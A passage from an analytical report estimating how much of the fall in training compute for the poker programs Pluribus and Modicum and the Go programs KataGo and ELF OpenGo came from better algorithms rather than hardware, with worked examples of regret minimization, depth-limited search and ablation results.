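| Libratus against four two-player specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 | about 70 to 225 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | −1 to 97 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Elias or Ferguson | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 3 to 62 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | −15 to 25 |

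Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus's win rate was lower than Libratus's, but the six-player game keeps margins down. Players fold most hands, winning or losing little on them, and the smaller stacks limit the amount at stake. Brown gave a more useful comparison in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, saying that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by about as much as Pluribus beat its opponents.

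Ten thousand hands are too few to measure a win rate precisely. The two-sided range for Pluribus's win rate in its first match runs from just below zero to almost 100 mbb/game. The result passed the researchers' significance test because they tested only whether Pluribus was ahead, which is an easier standard. A few hands can shift the result noticeably. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and including them raises the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game. Facebook AI reports a p-value of 0.021 for this match, while the scientific paper reports 0.028, and the extra hands would account for the difference.

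Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world, played Pluribus after the final version of the paper was submitted. He lost 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson 25, but only Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own. There is good evidence that Pluribus beats strong professionals, but it is still unclear whether it beats the very best specialist.

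All four of Libratus's opponents were also among the 13 professionals who faced a single copy of Pluribus. They specialized in the two-player game, so they were at their strongest against Libratus but not against Pluribus. Libratus also played 120,000 hands while they worked together to find its weaknesses, twelve times as many hands as Pluribus played in either of its main matches. If Pluribus's lead over the best human players is smaller than Libratus's was, the ratio is too high because Pluribus reached a lower standard.

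Libratus may also have been bigger than it needed to be. It won by such a wide margin that a smaller blueprint might have won as well, and its developers had no reason to look for the cheapest version that could win. This too would make the ratio too high. Pluribus reportedly passed human level after 20 hours, which suggests that it also used more computing than it needed. Correcting for that would raise the ratio again.

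None of these mismatches changes the price of a core hour, so they affect the hardware share only by changing the size of the total fall. If a Libratus with a tenth of the blueprint computing would have been as strong as Pluribus, the ratio would drop from 480 to 48. Assuming the price of a core hour halved, that drop would raise hardware's share from 10% to 15%.

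## How Pluribus got by with less computing

Pluribus learned in much the same way as Libratus, but from a far coarser version of the game. Two improvements to the learning algorithm probably made it about six times as fast. Blueprint computing fell 480-fold, and the remaining factor of about 80 most likely came from the blueprint being smaller. Pluribus could win with such a crude blueprint because it used a kind of search during play that needed less computing.

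### Learning from regret

Both programs computed their blueprints with Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization (MCCFR). An action's regret is the running score it builds up in self-play. "Counterfactual" refers to actions the player could have taken but didn't, and "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. The program has to sample because two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to visit even once.

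Brown and Sandholm describe how the program learns from a single simulated hand:

1. The program deals the cards and picks one player to improve.
2. At each of that player's decisions, it tries every available action. At every other player's decision, it draws one action at random from that player's current strategy.
3. When a line of play ends, the program carries the money won or lost back to the decisions that led there.
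4. At each of the chosen player's decisions, it updates the regret of every action. It then picks another player and deals a new hand.

The update in the last step is

R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v

Here R(a) is the regret of action a in one situation, which consists of the player's cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. v(a) is what action a earned in the simulated hand, and v is the average of v(a) over all actions, weighted by their current probabilities. The new strategy gives each action a probability proportional to its regret, with negative regrets counted as zero. If no regret is positive, every action is equally likely.

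Suppose that after earlier hands, the regrets are −50 for folding, 60 for calling and 20 for raising. The player then calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds. From this point on in the next simulated hand, folding earns nothing, calling loses $20 and raising wins $60. The weighted average is 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × 60 = 0, so each action's regret changes by the amount that action won or lost.

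| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret before | −50 | 60 | 20 |
| Probability before | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Earned in this hand | $0 | −$20 | $60 |
| Regret after | −50 | 40 | 80 |
| Probability after | 0% | 33% | 67% |

Raising may have won only because the opponent happened to hold weak cards, so one hand is little evidence, but the luck averages out over many hands. In a two-player game, the average of all the strategies used along the way approaches one that cannot lose in the long run, though this can be slow. According to *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026), the guaranteed limit on the basic method's error shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it can take four times as much computing.

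With six players the average strategy has no such guarantee, so the developers of Pluribus could stop keeping a running average for betting rounds after the first. They saved a copy of the current strategy every 200 minutes and averaged the copies at the end, which nearly halved the memory needed and reduced the computation per iteration.

### Discounting early hands and skipping bad actions

In the first simulated hands, every player acts at random, so the results are a poor guide to good play. Plain MCCFR still weights these results as heavily as later ones. An action that happens to do well against random opponents can build up a high regret that takes many later hands to reduce.

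Linear weighting makes later hands count for more. Every ten minutes, Pluribus multiplied all its regrets by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of ten-minute periods so far. The multipliers are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Most of the terms cancel in their product, which leaves the periods with weights in the ratio 1:2:3 and so on. After 400 minutes, the first ten minutes counted one-fortieth as much as the last ten. Pluribus then stopped applying the multipliers, less than 4% of the way through its training, because updating the whole table was no longer worth the time.

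Brown and Sandholm introduced the method in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), where it beat the best earlier algorithm, particularly in games that allow large mistakes. In parts of two-player hold'em, it made learning about three times as fast. Nobody had tried it on a large scale before Pluribus, and Brown and Sandholm write only that they "suspect" a similar gain in Pluribus.

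The other improvement was to skip hopeless actions most of the time. In the worked example the player never folds, yet the program still tries folding in every simulated hand. Simulating a fold takes little computing, but a bad raise can lead to a long sequence of further betting. After the first 200 minutes, Pluribus skipped actions with a regret below −300 million in 95% of iterations. In the other 5% it tried every action, in case a skipped one had become worthwhile. It also stopped any regret from falling below −310 million, so that a skipped action could recover quickly.

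Libratus already skipped bad actions, which had tripled its speed, so only Pluribus's refinements to this method count in comparing the two programs. Pluribus decided once per iteration whether to skip, while Libratus drew a random number for each action. Pluribus also never skipped actions in the last betting round or actions that immediately ended the hand, because skipping these saves little and can introduce errors. An older program's training suggests that such errors can matter. Brown and Sandholm report in *Baby Tartanian8* that they turned skipping off for the last five days because it seemed to hurt as the strategy neared its final form. Brown and Sandholm "suspect" that the refinements in Pluribus gave another factor of 2.

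### A much coarser blueprint

Libratus and Pluribus differed far more in the size of the game they solved. An abstraction shrinks poker by treating similar hands as identical, so they share one entry in the strategy table. The table below shows how many groups of hands each program distinguished. Modicum is a two-player program that Brown and Sandholm built with a colleague after Libratus and before Pluribus.

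| Betting round | Distinct hands | Libratus (2017) | Modicum (2018) | Pluribus (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | no grouping | no grouping | no grouping |
| Second | 1.29 million | no grouping | 30,000 | 200 |
| Third | 55 million | 2.5 million | 30,000 | 200 |
| Fourth | 2.4 billion | 1.25 million | 30,000 | 200 |

After the first betting round, Pluribus used between 6,000 and 12,500 times fewer groups of hands than Libratus. Fewer groups meant a smaller table of regrets, which needs less training because MCCFR must visit each entry many times before its regrets are reliable, and each visit to a group counts for every hand in it.

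Sharing entries between hands makes Pluribus's play cruder. In the second round, each entry covers an average of 6,434 different hands, and the best play for one may be wrong for another. Skipping bad actions reduces this problem. The program then rarely simulates weak hands in later rounds, so the shared strategy fits the hands that players actually hold there.

The developers had little choice but to use few groups of hands, because six-player poker has so many betting sequences. Pluribus's blueprint allowed 665 million sequences, of which 414 million came up in training. With 200 groups and four bytes per entry, those 414 million sequences fill about 330 gigabytes, which fits the reported memory use of less than half a terabyte. With 1.25 million groups, the smaller of the two numbers Libratus used, they would fill about 2,000 terabytes.

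### Looking ahead when cards are hidden

A chess program can look some moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and pick the move that leads to the best one, so it doesn't need a stored strategy for every position. This works because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on how the players got there. In poker, the value of a situation depends on what each player believes about the opponents' cards, and those beliefs depend on how the players would act with each hand they might hold.

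*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If both players do so, each choice earns zero on average. A program that looks one move ahead and uses those averages as its estimates will value all three choices equally, so it has no reason not to play rock every time. An opponent who notices will play paper and win every game.

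The mistake is to assume that the opponent will keep playing 40-40-20 whatever the program does. The remedy is to let the opponent choose how to play on from the point where the search stops. Each of the program's moves then has several values, one for each way the opponent might continue:

| Program's move | Opponent continues with rock | Opponent continues with paper | Opponent continues with scissors |
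|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The opponent must choose without seeing the program's move, just as a poker player acts without seeing the other player's cards. If the program always plays rock, the opponent picks paper and the program loses. Only the 40-40-20 mix avoids losing on average against all three continuations. Against rock, for instance, the program wins 1 point with paper 40% of the time and loses 2 points with scissors 20% of the time, for an average of 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.

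In poker, a complete list of the opponent's possible strategies would be as unmanageable as the game itself, so the programs use only a few. In Pluribus, each player still in the hand chooses among four strategies when the search reaches its depth limit. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. The developers made these versions by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five and rescaling. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the ratio in the folding version is 100:50:30, so it folds about 56% of the time. Pluribus lets the searching player choose as well as the opponents, whereas Modicum gave only the opponent a choice and played too defensively as a result.

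The method works well with only a few continuations. Brown, Sandholm and Amos tested it on a shortened form of hold'em, small enough that they could calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. The opponent bet three-quarters of the pot, but the program had prepared only for bets of half the pot and the full pot. With a single continuation, looking ahead did worse than treating the bet as one of those two sizes. With 16, it did almost as well as if the program had prepared for the bet from the start. A search to the end of the hand would have been about 10,000 times larger.

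This kind of search let Pluribus manage with a coarse blueprint. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which was usually too slow before the third betting round, so it needed a detailed blueprint for 1.29 million second-round hands. Pluribus normally played only the first round from its blueprint, where it treated every hand separately and considered the most bet sizes. From the second round on, it always searched, treating every hand in the current round separately and sorting the hands of later rounds into 500 groups. It used the coarse part of the blueprint only to estimate how play would continue beyond the depth limit.

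Pluribus also saved computation by using a search that an opponent could in theory exploit. The search assumes that the other players have so far acted as Pluribus would have in their place, so it can ignore hands that a sensible player would already have folded. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this made the search about four times as fast. Libratus's search came with a proven limit on how much an opponent could gain from it, but that proof works only for two players.

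In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, Li and Huang (2026) proved the first such limit for more than two players acting independently. The limit holds only if the program checks each new strategy and keeps the blueprint when the check fails. They also ran searches without the check on two very small three-player poker games. In 12% of cases in one game and 80% in the other, the new strategy gave some player noticeably more to gain by deviating. Pluribus played a far larger game, so its failure rate could be very different.

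### Why the factor of 100,000 doesn't belong in the training ratio

Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement behind six-player play and say it cut the computing and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. This estimate doesn't carry over to the comparison with Libratus, because its baseline is an imaginary six-player program that searches to the end of the hand. Libratus had only one opponent, and it could feasibly run such searches in the second half of a hand.

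The estimate also mainly concerns computing during play, which isn't counted as training. If the estimated saving from depth-limited search did apply to training, combining it with the sixfold saving from faster learning would mean that Libratus took 600,000 times as much computing to train as Pluribus. The actual ratio is 480. To explain the difference, the six-player game would have to take 1,250 times as much computing to train for as the two-player game, and nobody has measured that.

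### Dividing up the 480-fold fall

Both programs trained on the same supercomputer, so better chips explain almost none of the fall in core hours. The table divides that fall among the changes to the method. The shares are fractions of the logarithm of the total fall, as in the split between hardware and algorithms.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weighting | 3 | 18% | Developers' guess, supported by tests on parts of two-player poker |
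| Better skipping of bad actions | 2 | 11% | Developers' guess |
| Everything else, probably mostly the smaller blueprint | 80 | 71% | What remains of the total |
| Total | 480 | 100% | Published core hours |

The factor of 80 is what remains after dividing 480 by 6, and attributing it to the smaller blueprint is an inference. Testing it would have required an ablation, which means removing one improvement at a time and measuring the effect. The developers say this would have cost too much, because luck plays such a large part in no-limit poker and matches against people are slow and expensive. These are good reasons not to repeat the human matches, but weaker reasons not to play different versions of Pluribus against each other, much as the developers had played Modicum against other programs.

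Memory use gives a rough check on the factor of 80. Libratus's blueprint ran on 196 machines with 128 gigabytes each, about 25 terabytes in all, while Pluribus needed less than half a terabyte. If Libratus used most of its 25 terabytes, its blueprint took up around 50 times as much space, which is close to that factor. Pluribus also stored its blueprint more compactly, so the blueprints themselves may have differed by less.

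Some of the factor of 80 probably has other causes. Libratus's total includes idle cores, which may account for a factor of 2. Pluribus also ran on a single server, so it lost no time passing data between machines, though a larger blueprint would not have fitted on that server.

Better programming could also have helped. In *GPU-CFR*, Li and Huang made regret minimization run 30 to 80 times as fast as the fastest earlier GPU version on the same chip. They worked out the structure of the game once and stored it in a form that the chip can process in large batches. This gain counts towards the algorithmic share because it reduces the hours of computing needed, even though the learning rule is unchanged. Their program would not have helped with a blueprint, because it needs about 570 bytes for each point in the game tree. At that rate, the simplified game that Baby Tartanian8 solved would take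 up about 90,000 terabytes.

The two speedups are uncertain too. Tests on small parts of poker may not predict the gain over eight days of training, and multiplying the factors is valid only if neither improvement reduces the benefit of the other. If neither sped up training at this scale, the smaller blueprint and the minor causes would have to account for the full factor of 480.

### Modicum, a better-controlled test

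Modicum is stronger evidence that search can replace a detailed blueprint, because it played the same two-player game as the programs it was compared with. Brown, Sandholm and Amos computed its blueprint in 700 core hours, using 16 gigabytes of memory. They tested Modicum against two winners of the annual competition for poker programs, Baby Tartanian8 (2016) and Slumbot (2018).

| Program | Training (core hours) | Ratio to Modicum | Memory | Cost at Pluribus's rate | Modicum's win rate (mbb/game) |
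|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modicum | 700 | 1 | 16 GB | $8 | |
| Slumbot | 250,000 | 360 | 2 TB | $2,900 | 11 ± 9 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 2 million | 2,900 | 18 TB | $23,000 | 6 ± 5 |

Both wins are narrow but statistically significant. Cheaper hardware can explain little of the difference in cost. Even if the price of a core hour had halved between Baby Tartanian8 and Modicum, that would account for only 8% of the fall.

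The developers also ran the kind of ablation missing for Pluribus. They played the same blueprint with no search, with a simple search that assumed a single continuation, and with the full method.

| How Modicum played | Against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) | Against Slumbot (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with a single continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

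The 700-hour blueprint lost to both Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot on its own but beat them with search. Against Baby Tartanian8, about three-quarters of the improvement came from the simple search, which uses a single continuation. Adding more continuations gained another 16 mbb/game, which is more than chance would explain. Against Slumbot, it gained 12 mbb/game, which could be luck. So a program that searches can get by with a blueprint that takes little computing, and even the single-continuation method, which fails in rock-paper-scissors, is surprisingly useful in poker.

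Modicum also suggests that the saving did not require faster learning. Its developers describe the blueprint calculation as ordinary MCCFR and mention no linear weighting, yet it took about 2,900 times fewer core hours than Baby Tartanian8's.

The ratio of 2,900 still overstates Modicum's advantage. Baby Tartanian8's developers trained two versions, each with more betting options for one of the players, and kept half of each, so a single strategy would have taken about 1 million core hours. The competition also limited programs to 200 gigabytes, so the developers shrank their 16-terabyte strategy by storing only one action for each situation after the first betting round. If Modicum faced the competition version, its opponent was weaker than the strategy that 2 million core hours had produced.

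Modicum's opponents looked up stored strategies. Modicum kept computing during play, but this took only about 20 seconds a hand on four cores. It would have to play about 11 million hands before its training and play together used as much computing as Slumbot's training. The developers made the test harder for themselves by avoiding bet sizes that the stored strategies probably didn't cover, a weakness that would have been easy to exploit.

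Modicum never played human professionals, and its developers thought it was probably weaker than Libratus. Beating Slumbot also doesn't show that a program is hard to beat. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) reports that a simple program designed to exploit its opponents won about 4,000 mbb/game from a 2016 version of Slumbot, which would have lost only 750 mbb/game by folding every hand.

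NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), published the reviewers' reports, which raise several objections. One reviewer noted that the proof assumes the program plays its blueprint, which Modicum never does, so the theory offers inspiration but no guarantee. The same reviewer wanted a direct comparison with DeepStack, another depth-limited search program. After more than a million core hours of training, DeepStack had beaten professionals who were not specialists in the two-player game. Modicum's developers took its lack of published wins over leading programs as a sign that its method was weaker, and the reviewer replied that a missing experiment is not evidence of weakness.

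Brown, Sandholm and Amos give a plausible reason why Modicum needed less computing than DeepStack. DeepStack had to learn what a situation is worth for any beliefs the players might hold, assuming perfect play from there on. Modicum needed only the results of a few fixed strategies against its blueprint. Brown and his colleagues estimate that computing perfect play takes about 1,000 times as much computation as finding the best reply to a fixed strategy. Schmid, who helped develop DeepStack, agrees that Modicum's estimates are fast but notes that its method has "very limited guarantees" and that someone must design the estimates by hand for each new game.

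Another reviewer asked how the quality of the blueprint affects performance, and thought the developers could have found out easily. This is the most important missing evidence for explaining the fall in cost. Training blueprints for 70, 700 and 7,000 core hours, and using the same search with each, would show how much training the search replaces. Modicum provides only one data point for this comparison.

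### Poker programs since 2024

Few recent poker programs have a reported figure for the computing used in training. The clearest comes from *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026), which trained a neural network by self-play for four days on one Nvidia H200, or 96 GPU hours. The program doesn't group cards or search during play, and it learns which bet sizes to use. Over 900,000 hands against a recent version of Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand, so the two were about level.

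At the October 2026 H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the training would cost about $260, and somewhat more on the newer H200. That is roughly a tenth of the $2,900 for Slumbot, but about 30 times the cost of Modicum's blueprint. Modicum's blueprint was cheaper because Modicum could rely on search. Without search, the blueprint lost to Slumbot. Kubíček and colleagues left out search to test the learning method, so a program that combined the two might be both stronger and cheaper.

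*PokerSkill* (2026) puts Slumbot's training at "millions" of CPU hours, far more than the 250,000 core hours that Brown and colleagues give. The lower figure is specific to Slumbot and probably more reliable. If the higher one were right, both newer programs would have used an even smaller fraction of Slumbot's computing.

GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that searches during play, is the strongest two-player program with a recent result, but there is no published figure for its training compute to compare. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. It learned from hundreds of millions of self-play hands, but that number can't be converted into compute without knowing how much each hand required.

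The lowest figures come from programs built on language models, and they leave out most of the training. *PokerGPT* (2024) reports a win rate of 158 ± 49 mbb/hand against Slumbot after 9.5 GPU hours of training, compared with 580 for AlphaHoldem, an earlier neural network. The 9.5 hours cover only training an existing language model on poker, and that model had already taken far more computing to train.

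The win rate is also doubtful because the paper plots results from only 1,000 hands against Slumbot. Judging by the spread in Kubíček and colleagues' 900,000 hands, the margin of error for 1,000 hands would be around 1,100 mbb/hand unless the researchers corrected for luck. *PokerSkill* does no poker training and instead gives an existing language model written rules to follow. Its training cost is zero only if the cost of the language model is excluded.

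## Go: from AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo to KataGo

In June 2019 the Go program KataGo matched ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook, with about a fiftieth of the computing. Both trained on the same model of chip, so cheaper hardware explains almost none of the drop in cost. The factor of 50 is a less reliable measure of how much algorithms improved, because ELF probably used more computing than it needed. Comparisons between KataGo and another Go program, Leela Zero, give reductions in computing from 5-fold to about 80-fold.

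### Learning from search

KataGo and ELF both build on AlphaZero, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. Two Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Nothing is hidden, so a program can look ahead as in chess, but with up to 362 choices per turn it can follow only a few of the possible lines of play. AlphaZero uses a neural network to choose which ones. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of four steps:

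1. The network takes a position as input. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search follows 800 lines of play from that position. It favours moves with a high probability, moves that have led to good positions and moves it has rarely tried. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches.
3. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how many of the 800 lines began with it.
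4. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's proportions and its estimate closer to the actual result.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, the error that training reduces is

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, π(a) is the fraction of lines that began with a, and p(a) is the probability the network assigns to a.

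Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but 480 of the 800 lines begin with it. The target is then 60%, and training raises the probability. If the network's estimate was +0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate. A better network improves the next searches, which then supply better targets.

Self-play takes up nearly all the computing. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself, or about 2.5 trillion network evaluations if a game lasts 150 moves. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used 2,000 GPUs to play games and only 8 to train the network.

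### Three training bills

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street developed KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the totals below. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, and the V100 is an Nvidia GPU.

| Program | Chips used for self-play | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 first-generation Google TPUs | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 74 GPU-years |
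| KataGo, June 2019 | 16 V100s, later 24 | 1.4 GPU-years |

ELF's full run lasted 16 days, or 88 GPU-years, but Tian and colleagues took their final network from about 14 days in, after roughly 75 GPU-years. KataGo ran for 19 days on up to 28 GPUs, including those that trained and tested the network. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, ELF would have cost about $650,000 and KataGo about $12,000.

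The two programs were close in strength. Facebook AI (2019) had released ELF's networks, so Wu could play KataGo against them. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both programs searched 1,600 positions per move, a lead of 69 ± 36 points on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. In two matches with equal thinking time, KataGo led by 81 and 96 points.

The evidence that KataGo is superhuman is largely that it beat ELF, which had beaten top professionals. An early version of ELF won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, a result that would occur about once in a million tries if the players were equal. The final ELF network was about 150 points stronger. ELF searched around 80,000 positions per move against the professionals and far fewer against KataGo, though KataGo also won when ELF searched 16,000.

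The fall from 74 to 1.4 GPU-years is a factor of 53. A V100 hour provides the same amount of computing in both projects, so hardware explains almost none of the fall. The price of a V100 hour may have dropped a little between the two runs. If the runs were half a year apart and prices halved every two and a half years, hardware would account for about 3% of the fall in cost.

Wu also counted network evaluations, weighting those by larger networks more heavily. This count doesn't depend on the speed of the chips or the code, and it again gives a factor of about 50.

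KataGo needed about 4 times fewer games than ELF, and each game took about 13 times less computing. On a logarithmic scale, the drop in computing per game accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total saving in computing, and better sample efficiency (fewer games to reach a given strength) accounts for the rest. Some of KataGo's games took less computing because they used smaller boards.

### Converting TPU-years

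Dividing AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years by KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years gives 29, but the two units measure different amounts of work. According to DeepMind (2018), a first-generation TPU runs a trained network roughly as fast as Nvidia's Titan V, though the designs are not directly comparable. The Titan V is closely related to the V100, which suggests that one TPU is worth about one V100. Tian and colleagues imply that a TPU is worth more than that. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero played 2.5 self-play moves per second on each TPU, while ELF played about one per V100 with the same size of network and search.

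The length of AlphaZero's run is also uncertain. Silver and colleagues report 34 hours for Go, or 19 TPU-years. VentureBeat's coverage of the version published in 2018 gives 13 days, or 178 TPU-years. Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years would fit a three-day run. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Length of AlphaZero's run | TPU-years | Ratio to KataGo if a TPU equals one V100 | Ratio if a TPU equals 2.5 V100s |
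|---|---|---|---|
| 34 hours | 19 | 14 | 35 |
| 3 days | 41 | 29 | 73 |
| 13 days | 178 | 127 | 318 |

We can compare the training runs without converting between chips by counting games and the positions searched per move. AlphaZero played 21 million games in its 34-hour run and searched 800 positions per move. ELF played about 17 million games before its final network and searched 1,600 positions per move. If the games were of similar length, ELF used about 1.6 times as many evaluations as AlphaZero. If KataGo used a fiftieth as many as ELF, it used about a thirtieth as many as AlphaZero.

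DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to play against, so it is unknown whether it was as strong as KataGo. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, puts KataGo's saving at 40-fold in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026). He isn't certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero.

### What each technique saved

Unlike the developers of Pluribus, Wu ran ablations, each lasting about two days. Each speedup in the table is how many times longer KataGo took to reach a given strength without the technique listed.

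| Technique | Speedup | Share of a 50-fold fall | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of searches | 1.37 | 8% | No |
| Forcing the search to try more moves | 1.25 | 6% | No |
| Summarising the whole board | 1.60 | 12% | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | 7% | No |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 | 13% | Partly |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 | 11% | Yes |
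| All six multiplied together | 9.1 | 56% | |
| Remainder | 5.5 | 44% | |

**Varying the length of searches** eases a conflict in training the network's two outputs. Learning good move probabilities requires long searches, but learning to estimate the result requires many games, because each game supplies only one win or loss. KataGo searches briefly on most moves, which reduces the compute per game, and runs a long search on a random minority. It learns move probabilities only from the long searches.

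**Forcing the search to try more moves** helps find good moves that the network underrates. The program searches a minimum number of lines for each move it considers. It then removes the forced lines from the training target unless the move turned out well, so the network doesn't learn to favor moves just because the search was forced to try them.

Each standard layer in a Go network combines information only from neighbouring points. KataGo adds layers that compute averages and maximums over the entire board and feed them back into the local calculation, so a fight in one corner can influence the evaluation of another.

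**Predicting the opponent's reply** gives the network an extra training target. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but training on it makes the network's other outputs more accurate. The search has already produced the data for this training.

**Predicting ownership and score** gives the network more detailed feedback. Suppose a player loses because the opponent captured a group of stones that had looked safe. A program that learns only from the result needs many such games to learn that losing the group caused the defeat. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end, so its error appears at the points where the stones were. Wu suggests using this method wherever an outcome is the sum of smaller events, so the table counts it as only partly specific to Go.

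**Go-specific inputs** give the network information it would otherwise have to learn, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones. They also mark ladders, in which one player chases stones across the board and captures them through a long series of forced moves. Human beginners learn ladders after a few examples, but Tian and colleagues found that ELF never fully mastered them. Go-specific shortcuts also save a little time at the end of each game.

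The four general techniques together give a 3.6-fold speedup, and the two Go-specific ones give 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the general techniques account for 57% of the measured speedup. KataGo therefore achieved more than half of its efficiency gain without giving up AlphaZero's generality, although a developer working on a different game could not count on the full 9.1-fold speedup.

### Accounting for the rest of the factor of 50

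Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. Wu removed only one technique at a time, so the ablations don't show whether the factors can be multiplied. If two techniques correct the same weakness, removing either one would have little effect because the other would compensate.

The ablations also leave out some differences between the two programs. KataGo began with a small network and enlarged it three times. By Wu's measure, an evaluation by the smallest network takes about a 24th as much computation as one by the largest. If every game had used searches of similar length, starting small would have cut the computation for self-play by a factor of about 1.7 compared with using the largest network throughout. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since a large network might have learned more from the early games.

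ELF's long searches may also help explain its higher cost. ELF searched 1,600 positions per move, twice AlphaZero's 800. Wu's ablations compared KataGo's varying searches with fixed searches of at most 600 positions, so they don't measure the saving from searching fewer than 1,600. Halving the length of ELF's searches would have nearly halved its cost, though ELF might also have learned less from each game.

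ELF may also have trained for longer than necessary. Tian and colleagues trained the network on 1.5 million small batches and chose the version from after 1.29 million as the final one. They judged that 750,000 batches might have given similar strength. Stopping there would have cut the training cost by a factor of 1.7.

Together, the growing network, shorter searches and shorter training could account for a factor of about 6, slightly more than the missing 5.5. The estimates for all three are rough and near the upper end of what is plausible, so the close match is partly luck. Still, ordinary design differences seem large enough to explain the missing factor.

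On these figures, ELF was an inefficient baseline. With shorter searches and half the training, it might have needed about 22 GPU-years, and KataGo's reduction in compute would have been 15-fold. Tian and colleagues were trying to reproduce AlphaZero faithfully, not to reach the same strength with the least compute. Nobody has run this shorter version of ELF, so the 15-fold figure is best treated as a plausible low estimate.

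Some inefficiency may also have come from spreading the work over 2,000 GPUs. An ELF game took about an hour, but a new network was ready every 10 to 15 minutes, so a single game could mix moves from several networks. Tian and colleagues found that this mixing had a mild effect in their tests, but letting games continue while the network changed produced more than five times as much self-play on the same machines as AlphaGo Zero's method of stopping to test each new network.

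### The saving at different strengths

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero trained on volunteers' computers, is a second baseline. The first version of Wu's paper, from February 2019, compares it with KataGo's first serious run. The table gives self-play in billions of evaluations, adjusted for network size.

| Strength reached | Leela Zero | KataGo, February 2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
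| Strong club player | 46 | 0.56 | 82 |
| Top amateur | 85 | 2.5 | 34 |
| Strong professional or better | 157 | 30 | 5 |

The compute saving between the same two programs is therefore 82-fold or 5-fold, depending on the strength at which they are compared. Part of KataGo's early lead comes from bugs in Leela Zero that slowed learning in the first 10 to 15% of its run. These increased the compute needed to reach every later level, but had the largest proportional effect on the lowest ones. KataGo's small early networks probably helped too, since they can learn weak play with very little compute, but that advantage shrinks once the program needs a larger network.

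KataGo also had bugs. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu fixed several major ones before the June run, which overtook the February run in little more than three days with slightly less hardware. The February run had used up to 245 GPU-days, and the June run passed it after about 80. Bug fixes, better settings and minor optimisations thus reduced the compute needed about threefold in four months. All of that reduction counts towards the algorithmic share, though most people would not call a bug fix a better algorithm.

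The revised version of Wu's paper puts the June run's advantage over Leela Zero at a factor of 10, which is probably an underestimate. Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep as KataGo's, and Wu rated the programs by letting them search equal numbers of positions, which favours the larger network. Leela Zero also learned from games that ELF's networks had generated, and Wu left the computation used to generate those games out of Leela Zero's total.

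### KataGo since 2019

KataGo's third major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020. With 28 GPUs, it took 12 to 14 days, or about one GPU-year, to surpass the 19-day run of June 2019. The KataGo project estimates that the new run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the old one.

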